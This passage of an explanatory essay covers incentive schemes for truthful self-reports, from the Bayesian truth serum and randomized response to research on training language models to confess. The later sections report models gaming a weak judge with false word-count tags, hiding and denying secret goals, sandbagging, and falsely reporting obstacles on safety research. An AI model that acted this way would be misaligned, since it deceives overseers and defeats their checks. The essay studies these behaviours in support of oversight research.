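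The client must know these percentages beforehand. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from earlier answers, which works for a website with millions of reviews but may not work for building sites. The contractor must also know nothing else about what the electrician will say. Suppose she ran the test but knows that he spent the afternoon in another building and will say he didn't see the test. She then earns $19 for a true denial and $91 for a false admission. Miller and colleagues propose also asking people for such private information so that the payer can include it in the forecast.

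### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method for payers who don't know how the answers are related. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Prelec called it the Bayesian truth serum. The score for an answer is

log (share of respondents who gave it ÷ geometric mean of the shares they predicted).

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. Suppose 20% of respondents admit to something and everyone had predicted 10%. Using natural logarithms, "yes" scores log (0.20/0.10), or about 0.69, and "no" scores log (0.80/0.90), or about −0.12. Those who admitted it score well because their answer was more common than the group expected. Each person also gets a second score for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully. If the two parts have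 equal weight, all the scores add up to zero.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses the example of exaggerated tax deductions to explain why paying for surprisingly common answers should reward honesty. People who exaggerate their deductions tend to give higher estimates of how many others do it than people who don't. The group's average prediction lies between the two, so a person who exaggerates expects it to be too low and "yes" to be more common than predicted. A person who never exaggerates expects the same of "no".

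Suppose a trade association asks thousands of contractors whether they have ever signed off a test they didn't run. Before thinking about their own record, they all consider two possibilities equally likely: that 40% of contractors have done it, or that 10% have. A contractor who has done it treats her own case as evidence, so she puts the chance of the 40% figure at 80% and predicts that 34% will say yes. One who hasn't done it puts that chance at 40% and predicts 22%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

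| Answer | Score if 40% have done it | Score if 10% have done it | Average for someone who has | Average for someone who hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| No | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.02 |

Guilty and innocent contractors both do best by telling the truth, even though the guilty ones think they are in the minority. If each point is worth $100, a guilty contractor expects to earn about $30 more by admitting the conduct than by denying it. In a large group, the score works much like the logarithmic rule. Each answer stands for a belief about how common the conduct is, and the respondent does best by choosing the one that matches her own.

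Prelec's proof assumes a sample so large that no single answer changes the shares. It also assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them correctly, so that people with the same honest answer make the same predictions. Each respondent must expect the others to be honest and have no stake in her own answer beyond the payment. A guilty contractor who would pay $40 to avoid the embarrassment of a "yes" will give up the $30 and answer "no".

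The contractor must also be able to infer something about other people's conduct from her own. If every contractor already knew that exactly 20% of them had signed off a test they didn't run, they would all predict 20%, both answers would score zero, and nobody would gain by being honest. There is good evidence that people reason from their own case. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be than students who were not. But Weaver and Prelec doubt that people hold any belief about others that is independent of their own preferences, and note that like-minded people's predictions vary a great deal.

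### What psychologists admitted

In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published the best-known use of the method on misconduct. They emailed a survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, and 2,155 responded. For each of ten questionable research practices, respondents said whether they had ever engaged in it and estimated how many other psychologists had, and how many of those would admit it.

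The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores and gave money to charity instead. In one group, each respondent chose one of five charities, and the researchers truthfully told them that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. They didn't explain the formula, but said it came from an article in *Science* and gave a link. They told the control group only that they would make a donation on each respondent's behalf.

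| Practice | Control group | Truth serum group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% | .23 |
| Checking for significance, then deciding whether to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% | .46 |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | .90 |
| Stopping early after finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | below .005 |
| Rounding down a p-value | 22.0% | 23.3% | .58 |
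| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | .13 |
| Excluding data after seeing how that changes the result | 38.2% | 43.4% | .06 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | below .005 |
| Claiming without knowing it that demographics make no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% | .16 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | .07 |

Because they made ten comparisons, the researchers lowered the threshold for significance from .05 to .005. Only the differences for stopping data collection early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted met that threshold. The admission rate for falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that chance could explain the difference. Excluding falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

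The truth serum seemed to have the largest effect on the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, as one would expect if those were the ones people had been hiding. But this pattern depends heavily on one item, falsification. Without it, the correlation between the size of the effect and how defensible respondents thought the practice was is not statistically significant.

The researchers also used the two estimates about colleagues to work out how common each practice really was. If psychologists are right about what share of offenders would admit it, dividing the admission rate by that share gives the true rate. For falsifying data, three such methods gave an average of 9%, although only 1.7% had admitted it. That figure depends on what psychologists believe about one another, which may be based largely on rumour.

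All this assumes that a higher rate is a more accurate one. That is reasonable for falsifying data, which hardly anyone would admit without having done it, but less so for practices that are sometimes legitimate. The survey doesn't distinguish a researcher who left out one of two measures because they gave the same result from one who left out a measure because it didn't support the paper's conclusion. People who admitted a practice mostly thought they had been right to use it. When the researchers later asked participants to rate how justified the same practices were, whether or not they had used them, most ratings were low. Some of the extra admissions may therefore have come from people who stopped giving themselves the benefit of the doubt.

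A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish people who broke a rule once from those who break it all the time. In a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, the researchers offered half of them a scale from "never" to "frequently". That half admitted to an average of 6.0 of 25 practices, compared with 3.8 for those who could only answer yes or no. Nearly two thirds of the admissions on the scale were "once or twice". Many people who have broken a rule once apparently answer "no" when the only choices are yes and no. Offering the scale raised admissions by more than the truth serum did. Putting the questions in the first person made no difference.

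### Whether the formula did the work

The psychologists couldn't see how the score worked and never found out how any answer had scored. They knew only that researchers they had reason to trust had promised to reward honesty. That promise alone might have produced the whole effect, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the request for honesty from that of the incentive.

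In a series of experiments, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names, films, brands and scientific terms they recognized from a list. They had invented a third of the items, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was lying, careless or mistaken. In the second experiment, some people earned 25 cents for every item they said they recognized, which rewarded exaggeration. Others were paid according to their truth serum score, and saw after each item how much each of the two answers would have earned.

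| Payment | Invented items "recognized" |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | 24% |
| Flat fee plus 25 cents per item recognized | 55% |
| Truth serum | 13% |
| Truth serum plus 25 cents per item recognized | 16% |

The third experiment removed the promise. Twenty-seven people saw the payments after each item but were neither told how they worked nor asked to be honest. At first they claimed to recognize invented items about as often as anyone else, but by the last quarter of the survey their rate was below that of the flat-fee group. So people can learn to be honest from the payments, without any promise. But these people had feedback on 60 items to learn from, while the psychologists had none, so belief in the method must explain most of whatever effect it had on the psychologists.

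If believing in a scoring formula is enough to make people answer truthfully, a payer could promise one without using it. Psychologists once did something similar, connecting people to a fake lie detector to get more honest answers. Weaver and Prelec object to this kind of deception on ethical grounds. It would also stop working for a client who surveys the same contractors every year, because the contractors would eventually compare their payments.

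The effect may not carry over to other questions. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat a 2021 study in which the method had changed people's answers to four of seven questions about topics such as free will, torture and modesty. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 706 people in Britain. They found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary payment on any of the seven questions, although one p-value missed the corrected threshold of .007 by six millionths. They considered this a failed replication but didn't rule out small effects. Few people have a reason to lie about whether they believe in determinism, so the method may have had little dishonesty to reduce.

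Criminologists have more use for the truth serum because they depend on people's reports about their own offending. In 2014, Thomas Loughran, Raymond Paternoster and Kyle Thomas applied it to surveys about deterrence, the theory that people offend less when they expect punishment. Schoenegger and Verheyen count this study among those that found an effect.

### When everybody denies

Honesty earns the most under these methods only if other people are honest too. Suppose the electrician says he saw test seven whether or not he did. The contractor then earns $99 by denying that she skipped it, more than the $91 or $79 that honesty would earn her if he were honest. If the client pays the electrician for how well his answer predicts hers, he also does best by claiming he saw the test. Neither has a reason to change, and both earn more than they would if both told the truth.

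The truth serum can fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 contractors all intend to deny having signed off on a test they didn't run, and the survey accepts no prediction below 1%, so they all predict that 1% will say yes. If one of them admitted it instead, only 0.1% of the answers would be yes, against the predicted 1%, and she would score log 0.1, or about −2.3. At $100 a point, she would lose $230, whereas denying it along with everyone else would earn her about $1.

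Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the answers are in, then randomly choosing whom to compare each person with, so that people can't easily arrange to give matching answers. If the payments also add up to zero, the group as a whole can't gain from lying. The payer can look for suspicious patterns too, and bring in an outside expert when he finds one. None of this helps much if everybody would have denied wrongdoing without any arrangement.

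*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) makes honesty the most profitable equilibrium for yes-or-no questions by using a specially chosen scoring rule and making each payment depend on everybody else's answers. The method needs one answer to be more common than the other at the outset, since otherwise the payer can't distinguish a group of honest people from a group who all say the opposite of the truth. But a better-paid equilibrium attracts people only if they know about it. The paper describes an online experiment by Alice Gao and others in which people given peer-prediction payments told the truth less often than people given a flat fee. The experimenters had shown participants the payments without telling them that honesty was a good strategy. Students paid in chances of a prize also became less truthful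 when they saw the figures.

Choice-matching makes universal denial worthless instead. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, again ask for an answer and a prediction. They pay each respondent

λ × (her own prediction score) + (1 − λ) × (average prediction score of the others who gave her answer),

where λ is any number between 0 and 1. The guilty contractor in the example predicts that 34% will say yes. If she says yes, the second part of her pay depends on other people who predicted 34%, which she thinks is right. If she says no, it depends on people who predicted 22%. She therefore expects to earn more by joining the people who think as she does. Under the $100 quadratic rule with λ at one half, honesty is worth only 72 cents to her, because 34% and 22% are close together. All the scores in this example fall within about $5 of one another, though, so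 the client can subtract $94 from each and multiply the rest by 20, which makes honesty worth about $14.

A respondent gets nothing unless every possible answer appears somewhere on the other respondents' forms. If everyone else denies, the contractor earns zero whichever answer she gives, so an honest admission no longer costs her $230. Cvitanić and colleagues show that if people with the same honest answer behave alike, a yes-or-no question has only two kinds of strict equilibrium. Either everyone tells the truth, or everyone gives the false answer, which nobody is likely to choose. Universal denial is still an equilibrium, though not a strict one. The payment doesn't reward it, but slight embarrassment about admitting would be enough to sustain it.

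The method also works with tasks other than predicting other people's answers. A client could ask contractors to forecast what share of jobs will fail next year's inspections. The score then no longer depends on what others admit. If contractors who cut corners expect more failures, each contractor still does best by giving the same answer as people whose record resembles her own.

### One accused person

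All these designs work best for estimating how common something is among many people. The truth serum is close to useless for telling the client whether one contractor skipped test seven.

With one respondent, there are no shares to compare. Even if the client adds the contractor to a large survey, everyone who says yes gets the same score, regardless of what they did. A contractor who honestly admits signing off a test she didn't run loses $83 if only 10% of the trade have done the same, while her neighbour who denies it earns $16. In a survey of thousands, some honest people can lose without harm, because they expected to gain when they answered. But a contractor facing an accusation will find it hard to see why her pay should depend on how many strangers skipped a test.

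The contractor also has much more to lose than the psychologists, who risked nothing by answering because nobody could connect their answers to them. She might lose $500 for a skipped test, and the $30 she expects from the truth serum won't make up for it. Miller and colleagues point out that a payer can outweigh a known stake by multiplying the payments. With the electrician as a witness, honesty is worth $36 on a form that pays up to $100, so the form would have to pay up to about $1,400 to outweigh a $500 deduction. At that level, the contractor would also gain by paying the electrician for his answer.

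A person's honesty is easier to judge when they answer many questions. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, the people with the lowest total scores over 60 items tended to have claimed to recognize the most invented items. Three had such low totals that the researchers thought dropping them would improve the data. One of the three claimed to know an obscure rum but not Jim Beam. However, a low score on a single item proves nothing, and the contractor's client is asking about only one test.

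### Hiding the answer instead of paying for it

Anonymity may have done more than the donations to make the psychologists answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec think that for stigmatized behaviour, protecting people can work better than paying them, partly because basing someone's payment on their answers requires knowing which answers are theirs. They cite a 1998 study in which adolescents heard the questions through headphones and typed their answers on a computer. Reports of injecting drugs and of sex between males were three times as common as on an ordinary anonymous questionnaire.

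In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, which protects respondents even from the person who reads their answers. A common version uses a coin. Suppose the client asks 1,000 contractors whether they skipped a test on their last job. Each contractor tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads tick "yes" whatever they did, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 600 tick "yes", about 500 of them got heads. The other 100 came from the 500 or so who got tails, so about 20% of contractors skipped a test.

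The client learns little about any one contractor. A contractor who ticks "yes" has a one in three chance of having skipped a test, compared with one in five for contractors in general, and she can always say that her coin landed heads.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the coin adds so much chance variation that the client needs six times as many respondents as he would if everyone simply told the truth. If respondents roll a die instead, and only a one forces a "yes", most people answer the real question and the estimate improves, but each "yes" reveals more about the person who gave it.

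Randomized response removes much of the reason to lie but doesn't pay anyone to be honest, or even to follow the instructions. In this version, "no" is the only answer that clears a person, so an innocent contractor who tosses heads may not want to tick "yes" as instructed. If one in ten of those who toss heads refuses, the client counts 550 "yes" answers instead of 600 and concludes that 10% skipped a test, when the true figure is 20%. If a quarter refuse, he counts 475 and gets an estimate of minus 5%. Refusing is less tempting if a die is used to make some people say "yes" and others say "no", because then neither answer proves whether a person skipped a test.

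The truth serum gives people a reason to be honest but doesn't protect them if they admit wrongdoing, whereas randomized response provides only the protection. A client who wants to know how often contractors skip tests could provide some of each by surveying them anonymously and donating to charity according to their scores, as the psychologists' survey did. He could also use the result to set the baseline he subtracts when scoring individual forms.

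## Rewarding language models for confessing

Training makes an output more likely if it received a higher reward than the model's other attempts, so rewarding true confessions should produce more of them. In this way, the reward acts like a payment. Unlike a person who is paid, though, the model has nothing to spend the reward on, may not want it, and can learn only from confessions it happens to write during training.

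A language model learns its best answer by trial and error, whereas a contractor can work hers out from the terms of the form before she writes anything. If the model never writes an honest confession to a particular kind of cheating during training, a reward for honesty has nothing to reinforce, however large the reward is.

When Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times without rewarding honest reports, how often the models reported honestly depended largely on chance. In each of eight further tests, they took one half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random draws. In the most extreme test, the share of failures that the ten copies admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. Penalizing the model on failed attempts for drifting from its starting behaviour made the runs much more alike, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

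### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI rewards the report directly. After the model answers, the developer sends a message asking it for a confession. The confession follows the format described earlier, listing aims with a verdict on each and noting any uncertainties. A second model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the verdicts are accurate and the uncertainties are covered.

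The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a programming test keeps its reward for passing, and its confession earns a higher reward if it admits the cheating. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where offenders can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

A contractor offered these terms might skip tests in order to confess to skipping them. This is less of a risk for OpenAI, because it applies the confession's reward only to the text of the confession, so training doesn't directly reinforce the cheating that came before. The client can't do the same with a contractor, who plans the job and the confession together.

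OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way, using relatively little computation and data, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke an instruction, and would be about 9% if it did so in half the cases and 22% if it did so in a fifth. Most of these failures came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. The confessions also worked when the model wrote out no reasoning before its answer.

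### Why honesty might be the easier way to the reward

Models can fool the judge, and Barak and colleagues write that they wouldn't need confessions if they had a judge no model could fool. But they argue that fooling the judge is usually harder than telling the truth.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The trick then earns more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, it can deny the trick, which fools the judge half the time, or admit it and point to the lines of code that carry it out. Admitting the trick earns more if the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. Even when the task is very hard, the model can easily describe how it cheated, and more blatant cheating leaves better evidence.

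This comparison covers a model that knows it cheated. An innocent model must also earn more by denying. For a model that is unsure, the better choice depends on how likely it thinks it is that it cheated. Suppose an accepted confession, whether an admission or a denial, earns 1 and a rejected one earns nothing. The judge accepts 90% of true admissions, 10% of false admissions, 90% of true denials and 50% of false denials. If a model thinks it cheated with probability p, its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8 × p for admitting and 0.9 − 0.4 × p for denying, so admitting earns more only if p is above 67%. The table keeps the judge's acceptance rates for admissions fixed and varies those for denials.

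| False denials accepted | True denials accepted | A model does best to admit when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | Never |

If the judge is easy to fool, the model will first stop admitting the violations it is unsure about. OpenAI's format gives the model a place to list its doubts, but the judge reads and assesses them without applying a proper scoring rule to a stated probability. A model that estimates a 30% chance that it broke a rule therefore has no particular reason to report 30%.

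Critics object that the method rewards whatever the judge accepts, which is the truth only when the judge can recognize it. A model that always wrote the judge's own likely conclusion would earn as much as an honest model on easy cases and more on cases where the judge is wrong. Training could therefore favour imitating the judge over reporting what happened.

One of OpenAI's researchers replied that the model would have to predict the judge almost perfectly. If it has any real doubt about what the judge might notice, an admission backed by evidence is safer. This is a good answer for cheating that the judge has a fair chance of spotting, but not for the tampering described earlier, which the judge would almost never notice. That tampering led one commenter to propose a bonus for serious admissions.

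### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of the wrong counts.

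By the end of training, however, the model confessed nearly every time that it had got the word counts wrong. In its confession about the chef's letter, it said it had tried and failed to alternate the lengths, and it gave the first sentence as an example. Barak and colleagues think the judge could easily verify a wrong count once the confession pointed it out. The judge would presumably have accepted many false denials too, so the result fits their argument that admitting the error was the surer way to earn the reward. But few violations are easier to describe and check than a wrong word count.

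Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training, on kinds of tests that the training hadn't included. When the model had behaved well, the training changed little, and the model still mostly denied the bad behaviour or didn't mention it. When the model had behaved badly, the main change was that it called the behaviour uncertain less often and more often plainly admitted it as a failure to meet an objective.

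When a model that cheated answers "unsure", it could be hedging or honestly in doubt, and the comparison can't show which. Either way, the new confessions are more informative, because admissions rose much more when the model had cheated than when it hadn't. If training had only taught the model to say yes more often, admissions would have risen similarly in both cases.

Confessions seemed to get worse on the test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly, because full admissions became rarer after training. Most of the apparent failures were the borderline cases described earlier, in which the model admitted its wrong answers but not its reason for giving them. A judge can compare an answer with the correct one but has much less evidence for checking a motive, so a reward that depends on the judge may do little to make the model admit its motive.

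### Whether there was any dishonesty to correct

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that greater honesty explained OpenAI's results. The tests gave the model a reason to misbehave in its answer, but they didn't clearly give it a reason to lie in its confession. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before OpenAI trained it to confess, and the training helped only slightly. OpenAI had also found no intentional omissions in the trained model's wrong confessions. Marks asked for the same check on the model before this training. Gabriel Wu, a co-author of the paper, replied that they had run it and again found no intentional omissions. If the model wasn't lying before the training, the improvement can't have come from reduced lying.

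Marks first suspected that the model had only learned to write confessions that the judge scored highly. Wu pointed out that the judge used in training scored confessions for general accuracy, while the judge used in the tests checked something narrower, such as whether the confession suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly. Marks then dropped that explanation and guessed that the trained model was more thorough. Boaz Barak agreed that the tests weren't designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that the untrained model did well on them, but he maintained that the trained model's confessions were better and more precise.

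Wu raised another possibility, that length may explain part of the improvement. The training judge tended to give longer confessions higher scores, although this was only a correlation. A longer confession has more sentences that the second judge could misread as an admission. If that judge misread 1% of sentences this way, it would find an admission in 18% of 20-sentence confessions and 33% of 40-sentence ones, even if the model had done nothing wrong. Longer confessions would therefore raise false admissions along with true ones, and on some tests false admissions did rise. The rise was slight, which suggests that length doesn't explain all of the improvement.

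The word-count experiment seems harder to explain away, since the model had learned to trick one judge and still became more honest with the other. Marks answered that this might have happened without a reward for confessing. He weakly expected, based on unpublished experiments on programming tasks, that models become better at recognizing cheating as they learn to cheat. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a model on the same tasks without rewarding its confessions. Barak predicted that the accuracy of that model's confessions would stay flat, but said the run would be cumbersome and he couldn't promise it. Until someone does it, the experiment shows that confessions can stay accurate while answers get worse, but not that the reward caused this.

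### Models with something to hide

To test whether training can correct lies, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, first made a model that lies. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 using 385 simple factual questions, which means they trained it on written examples instead of rewards. They trained it to answer each question once correctly and once wrongly, and then, when asked, to say truthfully whether its answer had been true.

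The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one task, it had to plan travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, which were far more expensive. When the researchers asked directly about a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. When the fine-tuned model had no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

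None of the training examples involved secret goals, so the fine-tuned model's habit of admitting small factual errors had carried over to admitting its secret goals. It still pursued those goals as often as before.

The researchers then repeated the training, but taught the model only to admit wrong answers they had written for it, not to give wrong answers itself. Most of the effect disappeared. The original model was already honest about such answers, so this training had little to correct. Teaching the model to give wrong answers, without training it to admit them, lowered the accuracy of its reports about them from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). One part of the full training therefore made the model less honest about its answers, while the other taught it to be honest about them.

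In another variation, Li and colleagues collected very hard exam questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to call these answers false, which they were, did little to make it honest about its secret goals. Much of the effect returned when they instead trained it to call the answers true, as it believed. Under a proper scoring rule, a model earns the highest reward on average by reporting its own belief, but a training set that contains only confident mistakes rewards it for contradicting its beliefs.

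The secret goals came from instructions, so the model had to disobey an instruction in order to confess. After training, it followed the developer's instructions less often when a user contradicted them, 61% of the time instead of 72%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had different reasons to lie. Two of its five tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. It gave wrong answers when a user seemed to intend harm, and it misstated facts when it had to play a role such as a campaign worker. The other three tests used models trained to conceal something. One followed instructions written in code and denied doing so, one hid its goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored it, and one did badly at mathematics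 unless the question came with a password.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on unrelated examples of a model admitting to deceptive instructions or to an earlier lie. On average, the share of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The best combination reached nearly 80% or more on three of the tests. The model with the hidden goal was the hardest to make honest, and fine-tuning raised its share only to 36%.

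Both studies show that training can correct lies a model would otherwise tell, including lies the training examples never mentioned. Li and colleagues got almost complete admissions from a model that was hiding an instruction it had just read. Wang and colleagues had less success with models that had learned to lie during earlier training, which is probably closer to how a developer would create a dishonest model by accident. Both groups trained their models on honest reports written for cases where the researchers already knew the truth, and neither rewarded the models for confessing.

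Wang and colleagues also tested an idea close to OpenAI's by training models to be honest in a special mode, marked by a tag, while leaving the ordinary mode alone. This worked no better than training the model to be honest in general, and the models still sometimes lied in the honest mode. OpenAI can keep the two rewards separate, but both change the same model, so dishonesty learned through one may appear in behavior trained by the other. Marks, who took part in the study, still thinks a separate honest channel should be possible.

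Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, raise a problem with most experiments of this kind. They found that models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. If training changed what a model believes, its false denial is a mistake rather than a lie, and a method that corrects it hasn't been shown to work on lies.

### Admitting things that never happened

A model that confesses readily may also confess to things it didn't do. Wang and colleagues noticed this when they had the password-protected model write the user's next message in a conversation. In these messages, the model reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its correct ones. If half of its solutions were wrong, about a third of these reports would be false.

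Some models falsely confess much more than others. *Did you lie?* includes a test in which models answered questions about traits they had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, falsely admitted to four of these traits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models from Alibaba did so in at most 2.5%.

How models are asked to confess also matters. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) pressed models to name a hidden goal. Models that had none often made one up, typically to keep users engaged or promote their developer.

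The researchers tested a way to get models to confess without rewarding them for it. They started with 14 models, each trained to have a secret trait and to deny it. For each one, they trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on its answers to ordinary questions. The copies picked up the traits more readily than the habit of hiding them. When asked most directly, the secretive models confessed 22% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the copies.

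To check for false admissions, the researchers made another copy from a model with no secret trait. For 12 of the 14 traits, it falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time. But it falsely confessed to self-promotion 16.5% of the time, while the copy that had the trait confessed 97% of the time. At those rates, if only one model in 100 had the trait, an investigator who asked them all a leading question would get mostly false confessions, with only about 6% true.

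When asked about harmful behaviour, models err in the opposite direction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they would do in a described situation with what they actually do. Their direct answers hardly predicted their behaviour (a correlation of 0.04) and, on average, understated how harmful it was. Asking about models in general instead of the model itself removed most of the understatement. Asking which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak. A developer can't correct both errors by making the judge stricter or more lenient overall, because the direction of the error depends on the question.

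### What released models report

It is unclear how far developers use such methods in the models they sell. Barak and colleagues wanted to include confessions across all of OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning. This was possible because the judge doesn't need to know the right answers. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from its early training data to grading during reinforcement learning. That grading could include confessions, but the description is too general to tell. Wang and colleagues write that their best method, fine-tuning on honest examples, resembles what Anthropic already does.

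The newest models still leave things out of their ordinary reports. According to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Reporting an obstacle makes the work look less finished, even if the model didn't cause the obstacle and nobody would blame the model for it. A grader who scores the work and the report together may therefore give a lower score. That could explain the omissions, although the system card doesn't establish it. OpenAI's confessions avoid this problem by putting the admission in a separate output.

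OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, when working on safety research, sometimes abandoned working solutions and reported problems that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In a matched test, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes one of the researchers as saying that they have no evidence of a strategy, and that the model may find such tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them. When a model falsely reports an obstacle, it admits a failure but also excuses it. If a developer rewarded every reported obstacle without checking it, training would encourage more false reports.

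### A judge who never learns the truth

Confession training meets some of the conditions that make a payment for self-reports work. The reward for a confession depends on both the report and evidence about what happened, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer. However, this protects only the training reward. OpenAI wants to use confessions to find and correct bad behaviour, so a model with the goal of preserving its current behaviour would still have an incentive to hide it.

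The method also lacks a proper scoring rule for doubt and, more importantly, a judge who learns the truth. OpenAI points out that if it knew for certain that a model had broken a rule, it could penalize the violation directly. Because confession training doesn't require a known answer, OpenAI can use it on almost any task. But the contractor could work out her best answer because the client would eventually find out about test seven. In confession training, the judge's opinion replaces x, and the honest answer earns the most only if the judge's errors are small enough and occur where they don't favor a dishonest answer.

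Some evidence suggests that they may not. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a simple case to judge. A player presses one of two buttons each round, and a scorekeeper reports what the button paid. After the fourth round, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result. The models saw a verified record of one later round, which was enough to settle whether the scorekeeper was honest.

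The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, caught every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time, even when nothing in the game had changed. It cleared the honest scorekeeper 84% of the time when the record was about round five but only 40% of the time when it was about round six, although both records proved the same thing. These were older open models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a current model that can reason first would probably do better.

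Such a judge would lead models to confess too often, whereas one that is easy to fool would lead them to confess too rarely. Suppose the judge rejects every false denial but accepts only 62% of true ones, and treats admissions as in the earlier table. A model would then do best to admit cheating whenever it thought there was more than a 37% chance that it had cheated. If the judge also accepted more than 62% of false admissions, even a model that knew it was innocent would earn more by confessing.

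A developer can look for evidence besides the confession, such as the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, the reasoning or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some tests the confession helped. They note that these tests mostly measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which isn't what confessions are designed to report.

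Developers could come closest to a random audit by planting training tasks that have a hidden way to cheat. Because the developer knows about the cheat in advance, it can recognize false denials that the judge would have missed and measure how often the judge accepts each kind of report. Li's results suggest that honesty learned on such tasks could spread to others. But the planted tasks work as audits only if the model can't tell them apart from the rest. A model that recognizes them can earn the full reward by being honest on those alone, and according to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, that model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.
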